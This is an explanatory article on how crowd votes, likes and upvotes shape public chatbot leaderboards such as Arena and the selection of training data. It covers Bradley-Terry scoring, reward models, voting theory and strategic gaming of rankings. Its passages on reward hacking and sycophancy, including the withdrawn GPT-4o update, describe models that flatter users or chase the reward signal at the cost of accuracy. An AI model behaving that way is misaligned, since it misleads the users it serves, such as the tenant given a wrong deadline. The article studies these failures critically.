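# How popularity and crowd votes shape the ranking of model outputs and the selection of training data

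## How votes reach a ranking and a training set

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Many requests, such as for a condolence letter or advice about a quarrel at work, have no single correct answer, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. Developers therefore rely on what people like. Users vote on answers, press a thumbs-up or a heart, share replies they like, and upvote forum posts that developers later collect as training data. These signals are used to rank models, to help companies choose which version to release, and to select some of the text that later models learn from. This raises an old question about crowds, whether popular answers are also good ones, and a newer question about what happens to a model when its developers train it to be popular.

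### One answer and four routes

Suppose a tenant asks two models how long she has to dispute a deposit that her landlord has kept. One gives a long, warm reply with neat headings, which assures her that she is plainly in the right but gives the wrong deadline. The other model replies in four lines, gives the correct deadline, and adds that the landlord may be entitled to deduct something for damage. She prefers the warm reply. The effect of her preference depends on where she expresses it.

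On Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models, each vote counts as a win for one model and a loss for the other. The site was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before January 2026. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns all the wins and losses into one strength score per model, and the site ranks the models by score. Votes affect the models indirectly, when people at the companies read the ranking and act on it, sometimes before the public has heard of the model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, developers enter unreleased versions under codenames, often many variants of the same model, and the votes can influence which of them go forward. LMArena claimed in 2025 that voters had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. It gave no example, and as an evaluation company it has a strong interest in making that claim. Still, developers probably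 wouldn't test variants this way if they meant to ignore the results.

The other three routes lead into training, which has two broad stages. In pre-training, a model is trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Given the tenant's question, it might add more questions from other tenants, as a forum page would. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model answer questions instead. They give it sample conversations to imitate, which is called fine-tuning. Then they usually use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model write its own answers, score those answers, and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

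In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come indirectly from people. People first compare pairs of answers, as the tenant did. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. It takes in a question and an answer and outputs a number, and training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other. The chatbot is then trained against the reward model, without people rating its answers, because no company could ask a human about every one. The tenant meant only to judge one reply about a deposit. But if enough voters share her taste, the reward model will give higher numbers to warmth and neat headings in answers about tax or medicine, even on questions where nobody voted, and her failure to notice the wrong deadline will carry over too.

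A vote on Arena can help rank a model and later help train its successor or a rival. Arena's *How It Works* says that the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers to help them build better models. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research collective that then ran the site, also adopted a policy of periodically releasing 20% of its votes to the public, together with the questions, the answers and the identities of the models.

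Suppose the tenant pastes the warm reply into a housing forum, where sixty readers upvote it. Some months later, a team assembling training text downloads the forum. The web holds more text than anyone could read, and much of it is junk, so the team keeps only posts above a certain number of upvotes, including this reply. None of the sixty readers was thinking about language models when they voted, and some may only have wanted to cheer up a stranger. Their upvotes still filter the training data, whatever stage of training the team uses it for, and the filter doesn't distinguish between text written by people and text written by a model.

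Sharing can also select training data, without any vote count. If the tenant publishes her conversation, and a developer collects conversations that users have published, then the developer's next model learns from the replies that people liked enough to pass on and not from the ones they closed in irritation. When users select outputs that then become training data, the process is called curation. A well-known early case is Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot that LMSYS made by fine-tuning Meta's model LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. Vicuna topped the first ranking that Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published in *Chatbot Arena*. Curation can also repeat, when a model trained on users' favourites writes new answers, users pick favourites among those, and the next model learns from them. How far the models drift over repeated rounds depends partly on how much reference data the developers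 mix in, meaning training data that users did not pick from the model's own outputs.

### Kinds of vote and senses of quality

A preference vote is a person's answer when asked which of two or more responses they prefer. An engagement signal is behaviour that a company reads as approval, such as a like, a share or a return visit the next day. The company interprets this behaviour afterwards and can easily misread it. A tenant who got advice about her landlord from a chatbot may return the next day because the advice was good, or because she followed it and it failed. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply has features of both a vote and an engagement signal. The user means to praise the reply, but has usually seen no other answer to compare it with. Developers use engagement signals in training and like them because they accumulate through ordinary use. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down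 data to the training of an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, shortly before it withdrew the update for flattering people.

What the voter could see also matters. A blind vote is one that a person casts without knowing which model wrote the answer or how anyone else voted. On a forum, the sixty-first reader of the tenant's post sees the number 60 beside it before she reads it. That number is an example of visible popularity, which means a count, rank or label that people can see before they judge. Visible popularity can lead to herding, in which people judge something more or less favourably because earlier people did. Sixty blind votes are therefore close to sixty separate opinions, but if the votes were visible, some voters may have followed earlier ones, and the total doesn't show how many did.

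Testing whether votes track quality requires a standard of quality other than the vote, since otherwise the answer is yes by definition. Three such standards are in use, and they give different results more often than one might expect. The simplest is correctness. The deadline in the warm reply is wrong, however many people liked the reply. The second, expert judgment, is broader. A housing lawyer would mark the deadline wrong, but would also have a view on whether the tenant should write to the landlord before filing a claim, which may have no single right answer. The third is later benefit to the user. Here that means whether the tenant gets her money back, which is presumably what she cares about most. A correct reply may fail by this standard, for example if it is so curt that she gives up.

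Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement we can expect from a crowd. For the paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had Berkeley graduate students rejudge a sample of the site's comparisons. The students did not know which models they were reading, and they checked facts with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each comparison. Two of them agreed about 90% of the time on one pairing of models and about 79% on another. According to the paper, most of the disagreement arose over questions with no ground truth. On questions like those, a crowd that matched experts 80% of the time would be doing about as well as a second expert. Whether an answer helps the voter later is harder to study, because by the time the tenant hears from her landlord, she has closed the page where she voted.

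### Arena's procedure and history

Arena asks volunteers which of two replies they prefer because almost anyone can answer that. Scores out of ten would mean little, since one person might give a seven to a reply that another would give a nine, and nobody could hold a crowd of volunteers to a common grading scheme.

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts; the site offers no ready-made questions, in the hope of capturing the variety of real use. It selects two models and shows their replies side by side without names. The visitor can vote for one reply, a tie, or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until she can decide. After she votes, the site reveals the names and selects a new pair. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. In a separate mode, people choose two models by name and compare them. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them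 out of the public scores. Models sometimes reveal their identity by mentioning their own name or their maker's, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove those conversations.

LMArena picks models at random, but some are more likely to be picked than others. It has said that it shows new models more often to gather data on them quickly, and top-ranked models more often because visitors come for good models. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on closely matched pairs, where the order is most in doubt, and corrected for the uneven sampling when they computed the scores.

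The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT prompted a rush of open chatbots that were hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues published the first ranking on 3 May, after about a week of voting, with 4,700 votes on nine models. The winner, Vicuna, came from the same group that ran the contest, which looks slightly awkward in hindsight. Hiding the models' names from voters gives some protection against this conflict of interest, but it doesn't control who votes. By January 2024 the site had drawn about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. It moved to its own web address that September, when LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described it as ready to graduate from the collective. In 2025 its founders turned it into a company and raised $100 million in seed funding. Arena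 says it dropped the "LM" from its name on 28 January 2026, when it reported more than five million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

Published counts of Arena's votes differ widely. In mid-2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of just over 10 million comparisons. That is close to the total for the main text ranking alone, which Arena (2026) listed as 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November. The 82 million presumably includes votes from the separate rankings for images, video and web design, and perhaps votes that don't count towards any ranking.

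Most people who use LMArena in a given month may well not vote. In September 2025, the site had about three million monthly users and was collecting about two million votes a month, so even if nobody voted twice, about a third of users cast no vote. Chiang and colleagues expected voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. LMArena has described them more flatteringly as unpaid volunteers with a genuine interest in the answers, including specialists whom no labelling firm could hire. Both descriptions could be true of different voters, but neither was supported by a survey, and unpaid voters are free to skim the answers they judge.

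### The business of rank, and Goodhart's law

LMArena has sold what it learns from these votes since 16 September 2025, according to its blog. The company's *AI Evaluations* describes a service that offers model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how a model fares with the site's users, samples of the underlying feedback so that customers can check the results, and guaranteed delivery times. Angelopoulos announced that by June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Constantin noted that customers pay by usage, so the revenue does not recur as subscription revenue does. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

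Some of the customers are companies whose models Arena ranks. LMArena promised from the start to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of who pays, to keep the ranking free to read, and to offer flexible pricing to nonprofit and open-model groups. Even if LMArena keeps these promises, a developer who buys the detailed analysis learns more about what voters like than one who reads only the public table, and can use that knowledge to build its next model.

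Developers want that knowledge because a high rank is worth money to them. Software companies consult the table when they choose a model to build on. In a technology podcast, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, Bellan, Korosec and colleagues (2026) credited the site with influence over funding, product launches and publicity. A new model that enters at number one has a ready-made headline, even when its lead is small. In November 2026, only seven points on a scale of some 1,500 separated first place from second.

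Goodhart's law, named for the British economist Charles Goodhart, applies to rewards of this kind. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Meta supplied an example in April 2025, when it entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in the Arena ranking. This model differed from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena undertook to add the released version to the ranking and to tighten its rules. The votes for the experimental model may all have been sincere, but anyone who used its score to choose a model to download would have been relying on the score of a different model, which Meta had tuned to voters' preferences.

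The corresponding failure in training is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was supposed to measure. A reward model trained on votes from people like the tenant makes this easy. If those voters never checked deadlines, getting the deadline right doesn't raise the model's score, but adding a little more reassurance does every time. Taken far enough, this becomes sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users even when that makes answers less accurate or harms the users' own interests.

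## What the mathematics says a combined vote measures

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula behind Arena's scores in 1952. Developers usually train reward models with the same formula, so how it combines votes affects both Arena's rankings and reward models.

### From votes to scores

The formula gives each competitor a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

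P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A competitor three times as strong as its opponent should therefore win three votes in four. Doubling every strength would not change these chances, so only the ratios between strengths matter.

Statisticians can't observe the strengths directly, so they infer them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. If A's chance of winning each vote were p, the probability of this record would be proportional to p^64 × (1 − p)^36. That expression is largest when p is 0.64, which makes A about 1.78 times as strong as B. With hundreds of models, a computer adjusts all the strengths together. The fit is best when every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins.

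Arena reports strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a tenfold ratio is worth 400 points. For a lead of d points,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead has an expected win rate of 64%. The seven points between first and second place in November 2026 give the leader 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split with 95% confidence takes nearly ten thousand votes if only direct comparisons between the two models are used. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the top model won only 58% of its votes against the twentieth.

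People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system, and early versions of the site did use Elo. An Elo rating is a running total: after each game, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the result was a surprise. Suppose two models start level, with 32 points at stake in each vote, and A wins the first vote and B the second. Each has won once, but B ends up three points ahead because its win came later, when A had the higher rating. Taking order into account suits chess players, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. Chiang and colleagues switched to it because it gives better statistical estimates. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the range of the numbers on Arena still comes from Elo.

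The formula may well be wrong about voters. It gives each model a single strength for all voters, so it can't represent a model that programmers love and poets dislike. Chiang and colleagues point out that the fitted scores still settle on definite values as votes accumulate, and that statisticians can still calculate valid margins of error for them. But when voters disagree in this way, the scores no longer give the right odds for each pairing.

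### What the fit does with disagreement

Pooled votes nearly always depend on information left out of the fit, such as who the voter is or what the voter wanted the answer for. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to such votes ranks the candidates by Borda count, which is how often each is preferred on average to the others.

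The proof uses a condition that holds at the best fit. If every pair of models meets equally often, a model's total wins must equal the total that its strength predicts, and that predicted total rises with strength. A model with more wins therefore always gets a higher score, and ranking by total wins is the same as ranking by Borda count. Hays and colleagues note that the result can fail when some pairs meet more often than others, as they do on Arena. Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance that Arena would show that pair. If Arena shows one pair a tenth as often as another, each vote on it counts ten times as much.

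Borda count can give surprising results even with three candidates. Suppose 60% of voters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes honestly and consistently, the win rates are:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, yet B has the higher average and tops the ranking. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts B about 53 points above A, a gap that implies B will win 58% of their meetings, although it actually wins 40%. If C's developer withdraws it, only the 60 to 40 result between A and B remains, and A leads even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

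Putting B first is defensible, because B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of voters rank A last. When those voters place C between B and A, Borda count in effect treats this as a sign that they strongly prefer B to A. But this is weak evidence, since C is on the ballot only because somebody entered it.

It also lets developers manipulate the ranking. Suppose A's developer enters a slightly worse copy of A, which every voter ranks directly below the original. A beats the copy every time, so its average rises to 0.73, while B's falls to 0.6, and A takes the lead. A's supporters could also put A in the lead by voting dishonestly. If they voted for C whenever they saw B against C, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would lead without winning any extra votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that both kinds of tactic can move models up a ranking computed from real Arena votes.

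### When a majority is likely to be right

When voters are judging which answer is correct, rather than expressing taste, the classic reason for trusting the majority is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct answer from two. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

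The weak point is the assumption that voters err independently. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on 80% of questions. On the other 20%, the wrong answer is more persuasive, like the warm reply that gave the tenant the wrong deadline, and each voter is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the deceptive ones, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding a million more voters would leave it at about 80%, because they would tend to be wrong on the same questions.

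Copying does more damage. Suppose only the first five of the 101 voters judge for themselves, and the other 96 side with whichever answer is ahead after those five votes. The majority is then right about 68% of the time, the same as a majority of five, but the final count is always at least 99 to 2, which looks like overwhelming agreement.

Arena's blind voting makes copying difficult, but it does not reduce errors that voters share. Many votes can therefore establish very precisely which of two models ranks higher without showing whether that model gives more correct answers.

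### How far the winner can fall short

When a question has no single correct answer, one reasonable standard of quality is how much an answer benefits the average user. Votes are a poor guide to this because they record which answer people preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college, whose developer asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, American financial aid for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and would rather read something else. Training on their votes teaches the assistant to leave the grants out, which saves the majority a little time but may keep a poorer student from getting a college education.

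Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fit does rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average are random, independent and distributed in the same way for every answer. This condition might roughly hold for differences in mood or attention, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions vary widely about one answer and hardly at all about the alternatives. They proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

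Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer, and votes for the better of two answers with a probability that rises with the difference in benefit. A number, β (beta), sets how reliably votes follow benefits. At β = 5, a user whose benefits from the two answers are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while a user whose benefits are 0.1 and 0 does so only 62% of the time. The distortion of a voting rule is the highest average benefit that any answer could give, divided by the average benefit of the answer the rule picks, in the population where this ratio is largest.

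Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A's average benefit is 0.2, and every other answer's is 0.08. Yet A wins almost exactly half its votes against each of the others, because the votes of the many users who slightly prefer the other answer offset those of the few who strongly prefer A. A user whose preference is ten times as strong still gets only one vote, and the extra strength only makes that vote more likely to match the preference.

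If each user compares only one pair of answers, then by the theorem of Gölz and colleagues no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many answers to choose from. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best rule may pick a winner with only 40% of the achievable average benefit. Borda count does worse. Its distortion is always above this limit and grows at least in proportion to β when β is large, though it never exceeds the square of the limit, which at β = 5 is about 6.4. Oddly, some inconsistency in the votes helps. When people with a slight preference often vote the other way, the win rates carry some information about how strongly people feel, and perfectly consistent voters would remove it.

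These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real chatbot users come close to them. Gölz and colleagues also found that the loss can have no upper limit if voters compare some pairs much more often than others, which worried them because Arena shows new and top-ranked models more often. The weighting that Chiang and colleagues describe should remove most of that danger, since it is meant to estimate the ranking that would result if voters compared all pairs equally often.

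The result is worse for reward models. Developers normally keep the trained chatbot close to the original so that it doesn't drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Under this restriction, the worst-case distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback grows exponentially with β. This happens because the reward model is fitted to be accurate on pairs that voters often compared, at the expense of pairs they rarely compared, and the restriction can leave the chatbot choosing mainly between answers that voters rarely compared.

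### Copies and lucky draws

Hays and colleagues proved that a developer could gain by entering the same model twice, even if all voters had the same tastes and the Bradley-Terry formula described them perfectly. They define a model's quality as its true Bradley-Terry strength, the score it would get with unlimited votes. With a limited number of votes, the score depends partly on luck. Each copy gets its own votes, so the copies can score differently, and the developer advertises the highest score. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

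A copy also adds a competitor, which slightly shifts the other models' scores and could hurt the developer who entered it. Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and enough votes per pair, this effect becomes small and developers benefit from copying any model that has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning a ranking they care about. They also simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026 as the true scores. In the rankings for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, a single copy raised some models by about eight places. Gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which has more votes per pair, and almost zero for the very best and very worst models. Models just below a cluster of others with similar scores gained the most.

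The same luck inflates the top score even when nobody cheats, because the model that finishes first is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse of language model leaderboards, and estimates that halving the inflation takes about four times as many test tasks.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Developers must rank their own models in advance, and no model's final score can be higher than that of a model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks them first and second. If the first scores 1,490 and the second 1,510, the second is lowered to 1,490, so the developer gains nothing from the second copy's lucky score. In simulations, the gains from entering copies fell almost to zero, and the overall ranking became more accurate unless developers were very bad at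 ordering their own models.

The remedy has drawbacks. A developer who cares more about leading among open models than about the overall ranking may have reason to rank an open model above a better closed one, to protect the open model from the cap. On a live site, a developer could also enter copies one at a time, ranking each new copy above the earlier ones, until one scored well by chance. The proofs also assume that voters share the same tastes. In the three-candidate example, A's developer would honestly rank the slightly worse copy below A, so the cap would not lower A's score and A would still overtake B.

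### Training for the test

Developers can also improve a model's score by training it for the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analysed this as a game in *Leaderboard Incentives*. Each developer has a model with some underlying capability, which is the standard of quality here, and can pay for extra training that raises its score on one benchmark. The reward depends only on rank. Chen and colleagues assume that extra training has diminishing returns and that catching up is no easier for a weaker model at higher scores.

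They asked whether the developers could reach an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that none of them would want to change alone. In any equilibrium, nobody pays for extra training and the models are in the right order. But there is no equilibrium whenever overtaking the next model costs less than the higher rank is worth. If nobody trained for the test, some developer would profit by starting, and its rival would then have reason to respond. If the challenger gave up, the rival could save money by stopping too, which would make overtaking cheap again. Real developers may well be in this position near the top of Arena, where a few points separate models and first place makes headlines.

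Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmark organizers train every model on the same small amount of test-like material before scoring it. The models make the easy gains during this shared training, so further training improves their scores very little. They tried it with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Changing the order of two models would have taken 18 extra training steps without the shared training, and at least 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps. It is believable that shared training makes the order harder to change, but the larger number comes from taking curves fitted to 3,000-step runs and extending them to more than a hundred times that length.

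The method takes computing time, and Chen and colleagues admit that it blurs the difference between what a model can do and how well it adapts to the test. It would also be hard to use for votes. Arena would have to retrain every company's model on voters' preferences, and would then be ranking models that nobody can use. If voters reward flattery, the retrained models would all flatter, and Arena would rank them by how well they did it.

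Competition for votes need not make all models alike. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied developers who divide their effort among several skills to win as many comparisons as possible. Developers with the same abilities can settle on the same mixture of skills. But when two developers have different specialities, and each gets four times as much as the other from effort in its own, each can end up investing only in that speciality. In data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, they found that developers improved most where they had lagged behind but kept their particular strengths. The top of the ranking also became more crowded. This crowding is good for users, who get several strong models to choose from, but it reduces the effort needed to overtake a rival, which makes the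 unstable contest that Chen and colleagues describe more likely.

### Other ways to count

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking can respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter total control, and keep the order of two candidates independent of who else is running. Any such rule that replaces Borda count must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

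The maximal lotteries rule gives each candidate a probability of being chosen, set so that no rival would beat the random choice more than half the time. In the three-candidate example it picks A with certainty, because A beats both of the others, and it would still pick A if C withdrew. Gölz and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per user. A version for training, called Nash learning from human feedback, has the same guarantee even when developers keep the chatbot close to the original. The rule has drawbacks for a leaderboard, though. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it returns a lottery among them, which is of little help to a company deciding which model to buy. It also puts A first in the example, even though 40% of voters like A least.

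A minority may care less about which model wins than about finding one it likes near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations ranking six models. In one, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, tastes are mixed, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C. For each pair of models, the vote splits the same way in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry fit produces the same ranking, from A down to F. The top three include every user's favourite in the mixed population, but in the divided population they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

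Haghtalab and colleagues want rankings to be locally stable, meaning that for any cut-off k, no more than a 1/k share of users should prefer the same model outside the top k to every model inside it. The ranking for the divided population breaks this rule at the top three, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to A, B and C. The Bradley-Terry ranking could also break it in experiments derived from Arena data. Their method provably comes within a constant factor of stability and did better than that in the experiments. But it needs many comparisons from each person, a number that grows roughly in proportion to k, and in early 2024 the average voter on Chatbot Arena had cast fewer than three votes. A stable ranking is also harder to read, because if F came third to satisfy the minority, it would rank above models that beat it 60 to 40.

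A less drastic change is to keep the Bradley-Terry fit but give more weight to wins by highly placed models, as in the harmonic variant that Fleisig and colleagues tested. This limits the largest gains from entering extra models, but it also changes the existing order.

Developers could train reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. A wide range shows that people would probably disagree about the answer. Their training data came from votes that had rewarded helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others, with no labels to show which was which. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases. One version of the new model did so in 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted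 range, but its accuracy at picking the more helpful of two harmless answers fell from 68% to 66%. Judging answers this way suits replies that might be dangerous, but it would also penalize an answer that a few people badly need and most people dislike, such as the advice about Pell Grants.

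## What the vote records of public leaderboards show

### Small gaps at the top

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's main text ranking at the end of November 2026 with 1,527 points, seven more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. The table below is based on the 30 November edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column treats models as tied unless their margins of error separate them.

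| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Rank allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 3 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 3 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 3 |
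| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 4 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If Arena collected votes many times from the same kinds of voters on the same kinds of prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score the model would get from unlimited such votes. Until July 2025, Arena calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing thousands of votes at random from its records and recalculating the scores to see how much they varied. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same answer with far less computing.

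Margins of error shrink as votes accumulate, so new models have wide margins, and the leader's is the widest in the top ten. If the errors in the top two scores are independent, the seven-point gap between them has a margin of about 11 points either way. Carbon is more likely than not the better liked of the two, but the gap is too small to be sure.

Chiang and colleagues proposed that a model's rank be one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Applied to the published margins, this rule puts four models in a tie for first and the next five in a tie for third. The rule deliberately gives each model the benefit of the doubt, so the tie for first means only that the votes can't yet separate those four models.

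Ranks exaggerate small gaps because so many models have nearly the same score. The whole top ten spans 26 points, so the leader would win about 54% of its votes against the model in tenth place. Further down, a tiny change in score can move a model several places. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 24th with 1,485 points in IT之家's report of 16 November. A week later it had lost three points and five places, and a week after that it regained one point and two places. These changes in score were well within its margin of eight points. IT之家 prints a standing note telling readers to treat differences within the margin as ties, but it still announced in its 30 November headline that Gemini 4 Neon had taken third place, even though Neon had the same score as the model in fourth.

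Some gaps between models are larger than the margins of error. In Arena's separate ranking for web development, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,822 points, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,820, and the next model had 1,773. The margins of error were between 9 and 15 points, so the top two are clearly ahead of the rest, but the gap between them is too small to show which is first.

### Separating style from content

A model may win votes because its answers are longer or better laid out, even if their content is no better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates each model's strength with length and formatting held constant.

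Style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry fit for the differences between the two answers. On a logarithmic scale, the odds that A beats B become

log-odds = (strength of A − strength of B) + g₁ × (difference in length) + g₂ × (difference in lists) + g₃ × (difference in headings) + g₄ × (difference in bold text)

Each difference is relative. The length difference, for example, is A's length minus B's, divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to compare their effects.

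The fit estimates the four style effects and all the models' strengths together. It can separate them because the same two models meet on many prompts, and which one writes more varies. If the longer answer tends to win whichever model wrote it, the fit attributes those wins to length and the rest to the models' strengths.

Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, the usual choice in such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 points on Arena's scale, which gives it a 56% chance of beating an equally strong model. That gain is more than the entire spread of the top ten in November 2026. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long and the fit attributed part of length's effect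 to lists.

The adjustment moved some models a long way. The figures below are ranks in the overall table, with ties allowed.

| Model | Before | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

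Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked level with much larger ones partly because of their writing style. Claude 3 Opus gained most when LMSYS controlled only for formatting. On prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but in LMSYS's own figures the model stays sixth overall and rises only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

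LMArena later extended the method to tone, after noticing that newer models were more emotionally expressive. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In May 2026 Arena used the same method for two problems it had found in votes cast after the site switched a user from chatting with a single model to a comparison. Those voters favoured whichever answer appeared on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

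A preference for the left side of the screen is clearly a bias, but length and formatting are harder to classify because they can help the reader. If the tenant's warm reply had given the right deadline, its neat headings would have helped her find it. A step-by-step explanation is longer than a bare answer and often more useful, and a model that works through a problem may also be more likely to get it right. LMSYS gave this last case as an example of what its adjustment could get wrong. If good answers are long because they are thorough, controlling for length removes some of the credit a thorough model has earned. Arena acknowledges the same problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also be better.

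The case for the adjustment is that a developer can train a model to pad its answers much more easily than make it more knowledgeable. If padding wins votes, the unadjusted ranking gives developers a reason to pad. The adjusted ranking also suits a company that plans to impose its own format on the answers. Someone who will use a chatbot as it comes has more reason to look at the unadjusted ranking, since they will get the style along with the content.

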